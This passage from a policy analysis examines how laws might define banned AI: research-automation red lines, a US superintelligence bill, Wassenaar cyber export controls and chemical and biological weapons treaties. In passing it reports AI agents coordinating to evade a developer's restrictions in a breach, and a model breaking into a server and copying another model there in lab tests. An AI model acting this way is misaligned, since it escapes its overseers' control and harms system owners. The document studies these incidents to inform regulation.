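The regulator would also have to work out why research had sped up. A company that buys five times as many chips might finish its next model sooner without any help from AI. The best evidence would come from comparing research teams that have the newest model with teams that don't, but a company has little reason to withhold the model from some of its own researchers for months.

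Timing is also a problem if the threshold is part of a ban. OpenAI's test requires the faster pace to continue for several months. At four weeks per generation, the company would have built three new generations of models after three months, before a regulator had started to prove a breach.

### What AI researchers said about red lines

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were divided on whether red lines were a good way to deal with it.

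For a drafter, the most important objection came from a forecasting researcher at a non-profit, who said that a more concrete red line becomes "more decoupled" from the abstract risk of an intelligence explosion. The milestones that participants said they would watch for illustrate this, although they did not propose them as legal limits. One was an AI that writes 10,000 lines of code without an error. An inspector could check that fairly easily, but a model that did it while writing accounting software might be useless at designing experiments. Another was a tenfold increase in the productivity of AI researchers, which is much closer to the danger but much harder to measure.

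Participants also worried about enforcement and timing. A researcher at a frontier company thought verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". Another participant said a red line set too early could hold back useful work, while one set too late would be useless when needed. A former frontier-company researcher described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", and a crude rule does give a company less room to argue.

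The study is better evidence of what researchers argue than of how many hold each view. Only 14% of those invited took part, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal networks or other participants' recommendations. One author developed the categories alone, and the team used Anthropic's Claude to help classify people's positions. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments, so a participant could support one without wanting a ban.

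Almost all the participants favoured some form of transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Five clearly preferred this to fixed thresholds. A legislature could reasonably start with reporting even if it wanted a ban later, because a regulator would need the same information to apply either company's speed threshold.

### Whether better wording would save the ban

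Sanders and Casar argue that AI companies are building systems they neither fully understand nor control. Their main example is the Hugging Face breach, in which over 1,000 agents coordinated to get around OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Casar also objects to letting companies set limits based on their own risk tolerance, which he says no other industry is allowed to do.

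Some people inside the industry agree, including a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks that an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Sanders's bill is still unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

The breach is good evidence that companies need better containment and monitoring now. It supports a permanent ban on superintelligence only if control becomes harder as systems become more capable. This is plausible because a more capable system should be better at finding weaknesses in its restrictions, but the sponsors' examples do not show it.

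ITIF, a think tank for science and technology policy, opposes the bill. Its president, Daniel Castro, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, while many of the worst risks remain speculative. He also expects that China would keep developing AI regardless of what the United States does, and that a pause would therefore leave the risks in place and give China the lead. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause would start at once, before any agreement existed. His point about China is therefore a serious objection to the timing, even for someone who accepts the case for a ban.

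The loss Castro describes depends on the definitions, which he does not criticise. A ban on any system that outperforms people at most tasks could forbid many of the tools he hopes will help medicine. A ban limited to systems able to destroy humanity would forbid fewer of them, though perhaps still some, since a system that could redesign all of drug research might also be able to design a catastrophic pathogen.

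Better drafting could fix some of the faults in the Sanders–Casar wording. The bill could specify that "human" means the best specialists in each field, have a public body list the domains, and make clear that precursor characteristics lead to closer inspection instead of a ban. These changes would remove most of the risk to current products. But they would not make the test of destroying humanity provable, or make a threshold for automated research both precise and close to the danger.

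Those difficulties are most serious when a definition has to separate legal systems from criminal ones without anyone deciding beforehand which are allowed. The bill already contains another method. Its pause covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and after the pause any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. An inspector can check for a charter without deciding what superintelligence is.

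A redrafted bill could make it a crime to build advanced AI without a charter, and require the department to refuse a charter if the developer cannot show that its system will stay controllable. The department would still have to make difficult judgements, but it would make them before the system existed, and the developer would know whether it had permission. However, many systems above 10^25 operations would be far from superintelligent, and their developers would also have to wait for approval.

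## Why definitions fail on dual-use abilities: the case of cyber tools

A department that grants charters for advanced AI would still have to decide which abilities justify refusing one. This is hardest for dual-use abilities. A hospital's security team and a criminal who wants to blackmail the hospital both begin by looking for flaws in its software, and the same program can help both.

If every system that can do a useful task can also do a harmful one, and vice versa, a definition based only on ability must cover all of these systems or none. More precise wording would not help, because there would be no difference in ability to describe.

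The argument holds only where attack and defense overlap. Attackers and defenders both need to find flaws, and both write exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw. Defenders use them to prove that a flaw is serious. Locking a stranger's files and demanding a ransom has no defensive use, so a legislature could ban a program that does only that. It could not single out a general AI model in this way, because a model that writes good software can usually write the harmful parts of such a program too.

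Where the overlap is complete, the definition has to refer to something other than ability. There are five main candidates:

| Criterion | When looking for flaws would be lawful | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The user means to fix them | People can lie about their purpose or change it |
| User | The user belongs to the hospital's security team | Criminals can pose as security staff |
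| Authorisation | The hospital agreed to the test | Anyone can study their own copy of the same software |
| Scale | The user tests one network, not thousands | Large defenders also work at scale |
| Safeguards | The supplier vets users and blocks attacks | Blocks also hinder defenders, and users may get around them |

### The 2013 control on intrusion software

Governments have already tried to define hacking tools by what they do. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, 41 states at the time and 42 now, agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods whose export should require a licence. The arrangement cannot bind its members, who put the lists into their own laws.

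*Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) traces the control to the Arab Spring, when it emerged that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. Britain proposed to control "offensive cyber tools". According to IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, this meant malicious programs that governments can use to take over a device and extract its data. One target was FinFisher, a surveillance product that its makers marketed to secret police agencies.

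In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on a definition of "intrusion software". It covered software "specially designed or modified" to hide from monitoring tools or to get past a device's "protective countermeasures". The software also had to extract or modify data, or change the "standard execution path" of a program so that the program ran instructions from outside. A note excluded debuggers and some other ordinary programming tools.

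The members controlled products specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, such as the surveillance suites that companies sell to police forces, but not the intrusion software itself. According to the law and policy site Just Security, they were trying to separate surveillance products from exploits, which take much less time and software to create.

But the controls also covered "technology" for developing intrusion software. This brought exploits back under the controls, because much of what security researchers tell each other about a flaw would also help somebody write an exploit for it.

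### Why security researchers objected

The U.S. Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in the Federal Register in May 2015. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required exporters to get a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exemptions. The proposal covered penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weaknesses in their own networks by attacking them. It interpreted "technology" to include "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Officials would normally have refused a licence for anything with zero-day capabilities.

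The department received almost 300 comments. Google had by then paid over $4 million to outside researchers, from more than 30 countries, for security work on its own products and open-source software. Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, estimated that the company would need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of export licences. They thought the rule could cover emails, bug-tracking systems and even some in-person conversations. For example, an engineer in California might have needed a licence to explain a new flaw to a colleague in Zurich.

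The department said in its guidance that the rule would not cover information about a vulnerability and its causes, but Martin and Willis believed that it sometimes would. They wanted a standing exception for anyone who reports a flaw to the manufacturer so that it can be fixed. Security companies such as Symantec and FireEye objected that the definition of intrusion software could cover their protective products, because these attach to other programs and modify those programs' code.

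*The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (Bratus, 2015) explained why the definition caught so much. The definition's drafters wanted a technical description so that officials would not have to judge anyone's intent. But a program has no "standard execution path" that an expert can identify from its code. The phrase can only mean what the programmers intended the program to do, and they may not decide that a feature was a flaw until 20 years after they wrote it.

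Bratus pointed out that a security patch also makes a program run instructions from outside. The requirement to defeat protective countermeasures does not reliably exclude defenders' tools either. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, has its own protective measures, and defenders have to bypass them to recover the machine.

This objection is convincing for the part of the definition about execution paths. It is weaker for the part about software that secretly extracts data, which is a fair description of spyware, though a penetration tester may also need to copy a few files unnoticed to show a client that a thief could.

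Some of the trouble came from the American proposal rather than the Wassenaar text. The digital rights group EFF noted that Britain's version did not control exploits or affect the reporting of vulnerabilities. Even so, anyone drafting a treaty should worry that two governments that had agreed on the same words read them so differently.

### What the 2017 changes repaired

The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal, and the United States asked the other members to change the control. They refused in 2016 but agreed to three main changes in December 2017. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the American rule that finally put the control into effect, describes them:

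- The control on products now refers to "command and control" of intrusion software, in place of the broader words about operating it or communicating with it.
- The control on technology no longer applies to vulnerability disclosure or to cyber incident response.
- Products that only provide basic software updates are exempt.

The exemption for vulnerability disclosure applies if the recipient is responsible for fixing the flaw or coordinating the repair, and the purpose of the exchange is to get the flaw fixed. It applies regardless of what the information would enable someone to do. The members had therefore added a test of user and purpose to a definition that was supposed to work without one.

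The American rule goes further in this direction. It lets companies export the controlled items to most destinations without applying for a licence, but this permission does not cover government customers in a long list of countries. In some of those countries, it covers private customers only under certain conditions. It also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item against a computer system without the owner's authorisation.

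These changes made the burden much smaller. Export records for 2020 list 980 shipments in product categories that were already on the American control list, and 120 of them would have needed a licence application under the new rule. Google had expected thousands of applications from one company, although the two figures are not directly comparable because the records do not cover the new categories.

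The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) illustrates the revised rule with the example of an American expert who plans to train the security staff of a partner company in a country on the restricted list. The expert needs no licence to train the company's own staff, but needs one if officials of that country's government also attend, even though the slides and software are the same.

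The members did not change the definition of intrusion software. Much penetration-testing software is still specially designed to deliver and control intrusion software, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, though many such products fall under older encryption controls instead. Researchers who share unpublished exploit techniques with colleagues for general study cannot use the disclosure exemption, because the colleagues are not responsible for fixing anything. They have to rely on other provisions, such as the one for research they intend to publish.

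The control was also under-inclusive. The EU has applied it since 2015, but Hinck reports continued revelations of European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators. The control only requires a licence, so governments can still approve such sales.

States have nevertheless kept the control. In December 2019 they added offensive software to Wassenaar's separate munitions list, as Olejnik describes in *Software as munitions*. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) still treats Wassenaar's standards as a basis for controlling commercial hacking tools, and EU law makes those standards directly applicable in every member state.

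The poor definition was tolerable partly because it triggered a licence requirement, which officials could soften with exceptions. If the same words had defined a crime, security researchers would have had to stop work or risk prosecution until the members amended the definition. The amendment took four years, and the United States took almost four more to adopt it.

### Cyber wording in proposals on AI

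AI models increase the overlap between attack and defence, because one model can do the whole job even if nobody designed it for hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, went on general sale that same month. A customer who asks it to check a company's servers for weaknesses needs the same ability that the agents used to break in. Claude Opus 4.6, which programmers use for ordinary work, broke into a server and installed another model there in most of Palisade's test runs. Wassenaar's definition would probably cover neither model, because their developers did not "specially design" them to evade detection.

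The cyber example from the Global Call for AI Red Lines would ban the "uncontrolled release" of "cyberoffensive agents". "Cyberoffensive" has the same fault as "intrusion software". If it means agents that developers built for attack, the ban misses general models, but if it means any agent that can attack, the ban covers the agents a power company would want for testing its own defences.

The campaign's three minimum cases add other criteria. One is mass "social engineering" (tricking people into giving up their passwords, for example) that novices could carry out. Specifying the user and the scale helps, but companies also send fake phishing emails to thousands of employees to train them. Another is an autonomous, start-to-finish attack on a hardened infrastructure target. A regulator could test for that on a replica, but the test would not distinguish an attacker's agent from one that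 a power company had hired.

Banning the remaining case, finding and exploiting zero-days faster than defenders can patch them, could penalise the best defensive tools. Suppose a model finds 1,000 flaws a month in widely used software, its owner reports all of them privately, and the software's maintainers can fix 600. If the owner also has the model write exploits to prove that the flaws are real, the model arguably meets the definition. A criminal's model that finds five flaws a month doesn't meet it, although one of those flaws may be enough to shut down a hospital.

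"Uncontrolled release" is the most promising part of the wording, because it concerns what the developer does with the agent. A drafter could define it as giving access to people the developer has not identified, or giving access that the developer cannot withdraw. A power company could then still use the agent. But publishing the weights of a sufficiently capable model would always be a breach, and small organisations that depend on free models for their own security would lose access to them.

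The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, mentions help with a "cyber weapon" and a model that carries out a "cyberattack" without meaningful human oversight in its definition of catastrophic risk. The bill's definitions section explains 22 terms, but not these two.

The bill's condition that the help must not be publicly available works badly for cyber weapons. A newly discovered flaw is by definition not public, so a model that explains one to the software's maintainers meets this condition. The bill leaves open whether an exploit written to demonstrate the flaw is a "cyber weapon", so it is unclear whether the explanation counts as help with a weapon.

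The term "cyberattack" has a similar gap because the bill does not tie it to any crime. The provision next to it covers conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed it, so a court could look to criminal law for that provision's meaning. Without such a link, an autonomous penetration test that a bank has ordered might count as a cyberattack. Adding "without the authorisation of the system's owner", as in the American export rule, would exclude the bank's test. The phrase would not help classify a search for flaws in software that anyone can download, because the person searching needs nobody's permission.

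The bill limits the damage in two other ways. A catastrophic risk must involve harm on the same scale as in California's SB 53, so a model that finds flaws in a photo app is not a concern. When licensed outside assessors review the largest developers, they must also consider whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. These benefits can include its value to defenders, so the assessors do not need a definition that separates defence from attack. However, a developer cannot know the result of this weighing in advance.

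### The same problem in drug discovery

The same difficulty also arises in drug development. Developers use some AI models to propose new molecules and others to predict toxicity, so that they can discard the dangerous molecules. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported an experiment in which they rewarded predicted toxicity, which they would normally penalise. In under six hours, the system proposed about 40,000 molecules that it scored as sufficiently toxic.

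A toxicity predictor has to recognise poisons to reject them. A law that forbade the ability to identify highly toxic molecules would forbid a standard safety check on new medicines. Screening out poisons and searching for them differ only in the goal someone gives the system.

### Joining intent to immediate capability

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) proposes a definition under which an AI system counts as weaponised if somebody intentionally uses it to produce either of two effects, or if it has the "objective immediate capability" to produce them. The first effect is physical, digital or psychological harm. The second is an "asymmetric advantage" in conflict, which lets a smaller force neutralise a larger one. Material help towards either effect also counts.

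The part about intentional employment is meant to distinguish a terrorist from a toxicologist who uses the same model. Gupta and Reddie recognise that intent is hard to prove and that waiting for proof would prevent little, so the part about capability applies whatever the developer intended. To protect legitimate research, they require that the harmful effect be "immediate or achievable with low-resource modifications".

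Their example of a system outside the definition is a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to identify military targets. The test works well there because the retraining clearly separates the useful ability from the harmful one. It also covers small specialised systems that a law based on computing power would miss. The test works less well for the drug-discovery system. Reversing the reward is easy to do, so the system would probably count as weaponised even while a company used it only to look for medicines.

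A general model might be able to find zero-days and write working exploits as soon as a customer gets access to it. Because it needs no modification, the boundary that excludes the crop monitor from the definition would not exclude this model. Gupta and Reddie say that a system capable of generating zero-day exploits is weaponised "by virtue of its performance". The good intentions of its developer and nearly all its customers make no difference, because a system has to meet only one of the definition's two parts.

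Replacing "or" with "and" would protect the developer but remove most of the definition's preventive value. The model would fall outside the definition until somebody deliberately misused it, and by then that person could already have a copy.

Gupta and Reddie add that their definition can exclude a large model used for benign purposes if it has no credible misuse scenarios, but a general model that writes exploits will always have some. They also do not specify whether a model that refuses harmful requests still has the "immediate" capability. It probably does if its weights are public and a little training removes the refusals, but this is less clear if customers can reach the model only through its developer's servers.

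Gupta and Reddie want an independent public body to measure how quickly models find flaws and how often their exploits work. A model built for defenders should do well on both measures. The results would therefore help a regulator judge how strong a model is, but not whether it will do more for attackers or defenders.

Gupta and Reddie intend the definition mainly as a basis for export controls, licensing and decisions about release. It works better for those purposes than for a ban, since a regulator could use a high score as a reason to restrict who gets access. The American export rule restricts access to hacking tools in much the same way, but exporters usually know who their customers are. An AI company with millions of users would have to find out which of them are defenders, and it may have little evidence beyond what they type.

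## Purpose tests: the biological and chemical weapons conventions

Negotiators of weapons treaties had to deal with dual use long before AI models existed. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but the German army also used it to kill soldiers at Ypres in April 1915. The biological and chemical weapons conventions handle this overlap with a purpose test, a definition that prohibits a thing unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose. Arms control specialists call the treaties' version the general purpose criterion.

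Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, which the National Academies reprint, states may never develop, stockpile or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful ends. The article doesn't list forbidden agents, so a vaccine manufacturer may grow anthrax bacteria, but only in quantities that its peaceful work justifies. Article I separately forbids weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

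The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 defines chemical weapons in two steps. In the text on the website of the OPCW, which implements the treaty, a toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Every toxic chemical then counts as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and this exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

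The CWC permits four kinds of purpose: peaceful ones such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military purposes that do not depend on toxicity, such as fueling rockets; and law enforcement.

This wording requires more than a good intention. A government that holds 500 tonnes of nerve agent and says it is for testing gas masks breaks the treaty even if it is sincere, because no testing programme needs that much. Inspectors can measure the types and quantities, which limits how far a state can rely on its own account of its purposes.

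### Why negotiators chose a purpose test

Governments first tried to control the trade in chemicals. At a 1925 League of Nations conference on the arms trade, the American delegate Theodore Burton proposed banning the export of poison gases meant for war. The conference's military committee consulted scientists, who reported that all the materials for chemical warfare were in everyday industrial use. Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) quotes one of them, the French professor André Mayer, who saw "very little difference" between making medicines and making war gases.

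The committee unanimously rejected the export ban. The ban would have been unfair, since countries with a chemical industry could have kept making gas for themselves while others could no longer buy it. The delegates instead agreed on the Geneva Protocol, which forbids the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but not their possession. According to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025), the delegates had no good tools for distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate purposes.

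A League of Nations committee returned to the problem in its *Reply to the Questionnaire Submitted by the Bureau to the Special Committee* (1932). It considered a ban on substances suitable only for chemical warfare and named mustard gas as an example. But it warned that any list would soon need amending, because chemists would discover new poisons in ordinary research or find peaceful uses for the listed ones. Both happened. In the 1940s, for instance, doctors began treating cancer with nitrogen mustards, close relatives of mustard gas.

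The committee also insisted that a ban must not cover research on protection or substances with legitimate uses. Banning the research would give an advantage to anyone who cheated, and banning the substances would obstruct the chemical industry. The questionnaire the committee was answering had outlined an alternative that would leave manufacture unrestricted and make only the intention to wage chemical war illegal. Abnormally large output or stocks might reveal that intention.

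The general purpose criterion first appeared in full in the draft treaty of the disarmament conference of 1932 to 1934, according to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. That conference failed, but negotiators used the criterion again in the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. It allows legitimate industrial uses and also covers substances that nobody has yet invented. The BWC applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production", and *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, 2025) concludes from this wording that it already covers a pathogen designed by AI.

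### The schedules and the novichoks

Inspectors cannot check every toxic chemical, so the CWC adds three lists, called schedules. These determine which chemicals states must declare and which factories receive most of the inspections. The definition of a toxic chemical refers to the schedules only for verification, so the lists do not limit the ban.

Some governments have nevertheless tried to treat the lists as the whole prohibition. Daniel Feakes, in *The CWC Review Conference* (2002), a journal issue from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), writes that the negotiators never intended this. He explains that the OPCW's staff monitor only a small fraction of what states have promised, and that national authorities have to do the rest. A country whose criminal law covers only the listed chemicals therefore breaks its obligations, and terrorists could use it as a safe haven. Yet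 by the end of 2001, only 111 of the 145 member states had told the OPCW about their national authority.

The difference between the ban and the schedules mattered in March 2018, when attackers poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. They used a novichok, one of a family of Soviet-developed nerve agents that the schedules did not include. It was still a chemical weapon, because nobody had a permitted purpose for it. In November 2019 the member states added novichoks to the schedules, the first additions since the treaty took effect.

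Nine months later, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was not on the extended list either. SIPRI reports that at the OPCW's meetings in 2021, many delegations condemned the use of a novichok. If the convention had banned only the chemicals listed in its schedules, the poisoner could have argued that the substance was legal.

An AI law could copy this arrangement by listing the kinds of model that developers must declare and stating that an unlisted model can still be illegal.

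### The exception for law enforcement

The League committee had accepted that tear gas can be less harmful than bullets when police use it, but it worried that a state might prepare for war by stocking more than its police needed. It suggested that states report the substances, the devices and their number to an international commission, which would check whether the stocks were out of proportion to police needs.

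The CWC permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". The word "including" implies that law enforcement is broader than riot control, but the treaty does not specify how much broader. It defines riot control agents as chemicals whose effects disappear soon after exposure, but it does not expressly limit police to using them.

In October 2002, Chechen militants took hundreds of people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in an aerosol of drugs related to the anaesthetic fentanyl, and 129 hostages died, according to a U.S. State Department statement in Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*. The United States also suspected some countries of using the exception to hide work on weapons.

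The member states took 19 years to partly settle the point. In December 2021 they voted 85 to 10 to adopt the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), which declares such use "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The decision relies on the treaty's existing condition about types and quantities, and on scientific advice that these chemicals can have a very low safety margin as aerosols.

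The decision covers only aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system, so tear gas remains legal for police. The State Department therefore overstated the result when it said the vote had effectively ended the exemption. Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* points out that the ten states that opposed the decision, including Russia, may not feel bound by it.

An AI ban would face similar pressure on any exception for "security" or "public safety", particularly because governments would both write the exception and be its main users. A drafter could reduce the risk by specifying which systems the police may have and requiring them to declare each one, much as the League committee suggested for tear gas.

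### A biological treaty without inspectors

The BWC has a purpose test but no inspectors to apply it. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme until defectors exposed it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) connects the failure to detect the programme under the treaty with the treaty's reliance on states' own reports. Talks on a binding verification protocol collapsed in 2001. A working group has discussed the subject again since 2022, but Bijl and colleagues found in November 2025 that it had not reached consensus.

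Even with inspectors, defence research can be hard to tell apart from weapons research. A laboratory that wants to test a vaccine against a dangerous strain has to grow the strain, and one that wants to know how far an aerosol would spread may have to make one. The equipment and much of the data would be equally useful for an attack. Quantity is a weaker sign of purpose than it is with chemicals, since a small sample of bacteria can multiply into a large one within days.

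Bijl and colleagues propose inferring risk from how a facility operates instead of trying to prove intent. Assessors would rate each facility from Tier 1 (safe) to Tier 4 (possible deliberate misuse) on four indicators: technical risk, management oversight, negligence and transparency. Unexplained stocks of a dangerous agent, missing safety plans or a refusal to accept audits would count against a laboratory. Because a poor rating would not be an accusation of making weapons, governments might be more willing to take part.

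However, their proposal allows assessors to average the four ratings. A facility with a 4 for technical risk, 1 for oversight, 1 for negligence and 2 for transparency would average 2, a tier described in the framework as probably peaceful. A well-organised weapons programme could lower its average by keeping excellent paperwork. Assessors could avoid this by investigating any facility with a 4 for technical risk, whatever its average.

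AI may make the assessors' task easier and harder. DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, expect it to strengthen biological surveillance but also to help states work out what that surveillance would miss.

### Applying the test to an AI model

A legislature could adapt the CWC's definition to AI in three steps. It would first define a broad class of dangerous systems, such as models that can substantially help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. This class corresponds to the treaty's broad definition of a toxic chemical, although measuring how much a model helps is much harder than measuring toxicity. The legislature would then list permitted purposes, such as medicine, research and defence. Finally, it would require the types and quantities of systems a developer holds to be consistent with those purposes.

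The second step requires deciding whose purpose counts. A drum of chemicals usually has one owner at a time, but a commercial model has a developer and perhaps millions of users. The developer's purpose is normally to sell a useful assistant, so a test based on that purpose would permit almost every model on the market. If the users' purposes counted, the same model would be lawful for a pharmacist and unlawful for a terrorist, and an inspector at the developer's offices could not tell which kind of user it was for.

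The third step does not work for general models. A model's purpose cannot be inferred from its type, because the same weights that help with a nerve agent also help with homework. It cannot be inferred from the number of running copies either, because a popular chatbot may have ten thousand while a weapons programme might need only one. Under the CWC, a plant can count as a weapons facility if it makes a chemical whose permitted uses in that country do not exceed one tonne a year, but there is no comparable figure for a model.

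Without the third step, the authorities would have little evidence of purpose beyond the developer's own statements. They would need other evidence, and the developer's choices in building and distributing the model could provide some.

One such choice is the training data. A general model learns virology from the same books and papers as other subjects, so its knowledge of virology doesn't show what its developers intended. Leaving data out is more informative. Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA, and its developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. This is good evidence of caution, but a court could not infer a hostile purpose from including data on such viruses, because vaccine researchers need it.

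Removing a model's safeguards looks more suspicious, but safety researchers do it too, as Hong and colleagues did for their laboratory trial. In 1932, the League committee similarly noted that testing gas masks requires real poison, but extremely little compared with an attack, and thought that states could limit the amount by weight. A law could likewise allow a laboratory to keep an unfiltered model on named machines for a named group of people. Letting anyone download that model would be out of proportion to a testing purpose. The number of people with access would then help show whether the purpose was permitted, as quantity does in the CWC.

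Companies that manufacture DNA to order can check who their customers are, compare each order with known dangerous sequences, and look for buyers who split a suspicious order into pieces. The Belfer Center notes that American rules do not require all private suppliers to do this. An AI company that sold a virus-design tool without checking its buyers would be careless, but carelessness alone would not violate a ban based on hostile purpose. A drafter could address this by making screening a condition of the exception, so that a supplier could claim a peaceful purpose only if it had checked its customers. This condition would effectively forbid publishing the weights of any covered model.

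Specialised fine-tuning is probably the best evidence of the four, because it takes deliberate effort and leaves records of what data a team chose and what results it rewarded. A team that trained a model on methods for producing nerve agents, and scored it on the yield, would find it hard to claim it was developing a general assistant. The team might still have a protective purpose, such as predicting what an attacker would try. A small fine-tuning run is also easy to hide, and a user might get a similar result by giving an ordinary model the right documents.

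A legislature could combine these signs in a rebuttable presumption, which treats a fact as proved unless the accused disproves it. If a developer had fine-tuned a model on weapons work, removed its safeguards and given it to customers it had not checked, the developer would have to show a permitted purpose. The purpose test can define an individual crime, as in the draft convention printed in the Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (1998), but a criminal court would want strong evidence of what the accused intended.

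### Biological design tools

The purpose test fits narrow tools better than general models. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) summarised discussions in which participants distinguished general models, which give more people access to biological knowledge, from biological design tools, which may increase what experts can do. The participants doubted that one set of rules would suit both.

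A design tool's purpose is easier to infer from its type than a chatbot's is. A model that predicts how proteins fold has many uses, while one that only searches for changes that help a virus escape immunity has few. Users of design tools are also more likely than chatbot users to work at institutions with research plans and safety committees, which assessors could examine using indicators like those Bijl and colleagues propose.

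A purpose test could also consider the type and quantity of a design tool's output. The Future of Life Institute reports that when Urbina and colleagues rewarded a drug-discovery system for toxicity, its output included the nerve agent VX and thousands of new and possibly toxic substances. A drug company needs a toxicity predictor but has no obvious need for a ranked list of thousands of likely poisons, so the test could allow the predictor and treat the list as suspect. Urbina and colleagues made their list for a good reason, to demonstrate the danger. The law would therefore need an exception for protective research, with a limit on how many such molecules anyone may keep.

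Some of the difficulty would remain. In 2026, American researchers used AI to design viruses that attack bacteria such as *E. coli*. Their purpose was clearly peaceful, but similar methods might work on viruses that infect people. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI 2025) warns that biological AI tools complicate the BWC's allowance for research on preventing disease. Many of these tools can also run on a single computer, so an inspector might never find the relevant one.

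### Is an international agreement realistic?

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, Lewis (2026) argues that calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons are disconnected from reality. In his view, the major powers would have to see the same threat, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban missile crisis, and agree that it needs a joint response. He sees no willingness to respond jointly in China or Russia. The number of participants would also have to be small, which he thinks rules out starting at the United Nations.

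Lewis adds that dual use makes controls hard to design and verify. Earlier negotiators considered restrictions on breweries, because brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples wrongly seemed to link it to weapons. He also thinks AI makes weapons easier to design but no more attractive to use, since a disease is unpredictable and may infect the attacker's own side.

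The last point is the weakest. Lewis writes that nobody has used biological weapons except in two small attacks, but Japan spread plague in Chinese cities during the Second World War. NTI argues that AI could also change the incentives by helping people engineer organisms that act only under certain conditions or die out after a set time. That remains speculative, but such organisms would give attackers less reason to fear their own weapon.

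His political judgement has proved more accurate. Before President Trump met President Xi in September, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) predicted in *AI Safety* that there would be little agreement on AI, and the two countries' deal on AI incidents is narrow. Chris McGuire, a former American arms control official, also thinks a broad deal is extremely unlikely today, but he argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* that Washington can act now to make one more likely later. Goldsmith, an AI governance specialist in Sydney, thinks both countries have an interest in managing the biological risks of open-weight models.

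The strongest reply to Lewis is that much of the agreement already exists. The BWC has 189 member states, including China, Russia and the United States. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, it effectively bans everything from the development of biological weapons to their use. Bijl and colleagues conclude that no new definition is needed to cover AI. States could instead adopt a shared understanding of how the existing words apply, as the CWC's members did for aerosols in 2021. Lewis's position is close to this, since he favours asking what would supplement existing agreements. But the CWC's members could outvote Russia, whereas the BWC's review conferences work by consensus, so one government could block a shared understanding there.

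The treaties also leave a gap that matters more for AI than for chemistry. They forbid weapons and the agents in them, and an AI model is neither. The CWC does forbid states to assist anyone "in any way" with a prohibited activity, so a government would breach it by supplying a model to another country's chemical weapons programme. But the treaties bind companies only through national law, and they give legislators no test for deciding whether a company that knows of no such programme may publish a model for general use.

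To write that test, governments would need information that companies usually have first. Lewis would not let companies take part as equals with states, because he fears the negotiations would turn into seminars. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* argues for a standing forum in which developers and outside security experts would decide together which new abilities need scrutiny or limits. Governments could get technical advice from such a forum and still decide for themselves what to forbid.

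## Design and effect tests: mines, lasers, cluster munitions and autonomous weapons

The general purpose criterion depends on why somebody holds a substance, while definitions in treaties on conventional weapons mostly depend on the weapon itself. Some use a design test, based on what the weapon's makers built it to do. Others come closer to an effect test, based on what the weapon actually does, whatever its makers intended. The four treaty definitions below all contain the word "designed" but work very differently because of their exact wording.

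| Weapon | Operative words | Outside the definition |
|---|---|---|
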